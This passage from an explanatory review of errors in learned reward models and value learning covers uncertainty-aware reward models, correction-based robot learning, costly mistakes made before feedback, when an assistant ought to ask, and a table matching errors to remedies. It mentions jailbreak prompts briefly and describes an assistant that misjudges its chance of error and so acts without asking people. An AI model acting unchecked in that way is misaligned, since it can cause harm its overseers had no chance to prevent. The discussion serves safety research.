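Hadfield-Menell suggests training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that something is missing, though it doesn't show what. In one test, the training data mixed comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness without marking which were which. The model predicted wider ranges for answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training and often set helpfulness against harmlessness.

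Robotics researchers had run into the same limit earlier. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes robots that use people's corrections to learn how much weight to give each feature on a fixed list. If a correction matches none of the listed features, no set of weights can represent it, so the paper proposes learning rewards without a fixed list.

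### Feedback that comes too late

Even with the right form, a system may make its worst mistakes before it gets any feedback. Wynn and colleagues' program used people's own similarity judgments and still took 38 bad actions while learning. Such actions would be unacceptable if they leaked medical records or deleted a company's data. Wynn and colleagues also note that collecting more feedback is sometimes impossible. People may not notice the mistake, or may not yet have a view about a new kind of case.

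An assistant that is unsure of the right weights can ask before it acts. Suppose that a wrong action is 100 times as bad as the interruption of asking. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of being wrong is above 1 percent. But if the true chance is 5 percent and the assistant estimates it at 0.5 percent, it will go ahead without asking. Deferring to people therefore depends on estimating the chance of error accurately, and an assistant that is missing a variable may not detect any reason to ask.

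### Matching the remedy to the error

| Error | Remedy | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain value weights for a person or place | A few well-chosen local comparisons | Good for simulated users, limited for real people, little for places |
| Failure to learn from local evidence | Training on a Bayesian learner's guesses | Good for small models making recommendations |
| Uncertain weights where mistakes are costly | Asking people or deferring to them | A reasonable argument, which these experiments did not test |
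| Several forms that fit the training data equally well | More varied training | Good in simple games and mazes, some in reward models |
| A missing variable | Recording or learning the variable | Some, from reward models that track individual raters |

The best evidence for varied training is still the CoinRun experiment with displaced coins. For reward models, *reWordBench* reports that training a model to give paraphrases similar scores also made it more robust to other kinds of change. On one difficult set of conversations, this training roughly halved the loss of accuracy.

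Paraphrases can teach a reward model to ignore wording, but they can't teach it that experts and beginners need different explanations. To learn that, the model would need training data that includes both kinds of reader and some way to tell them apart.
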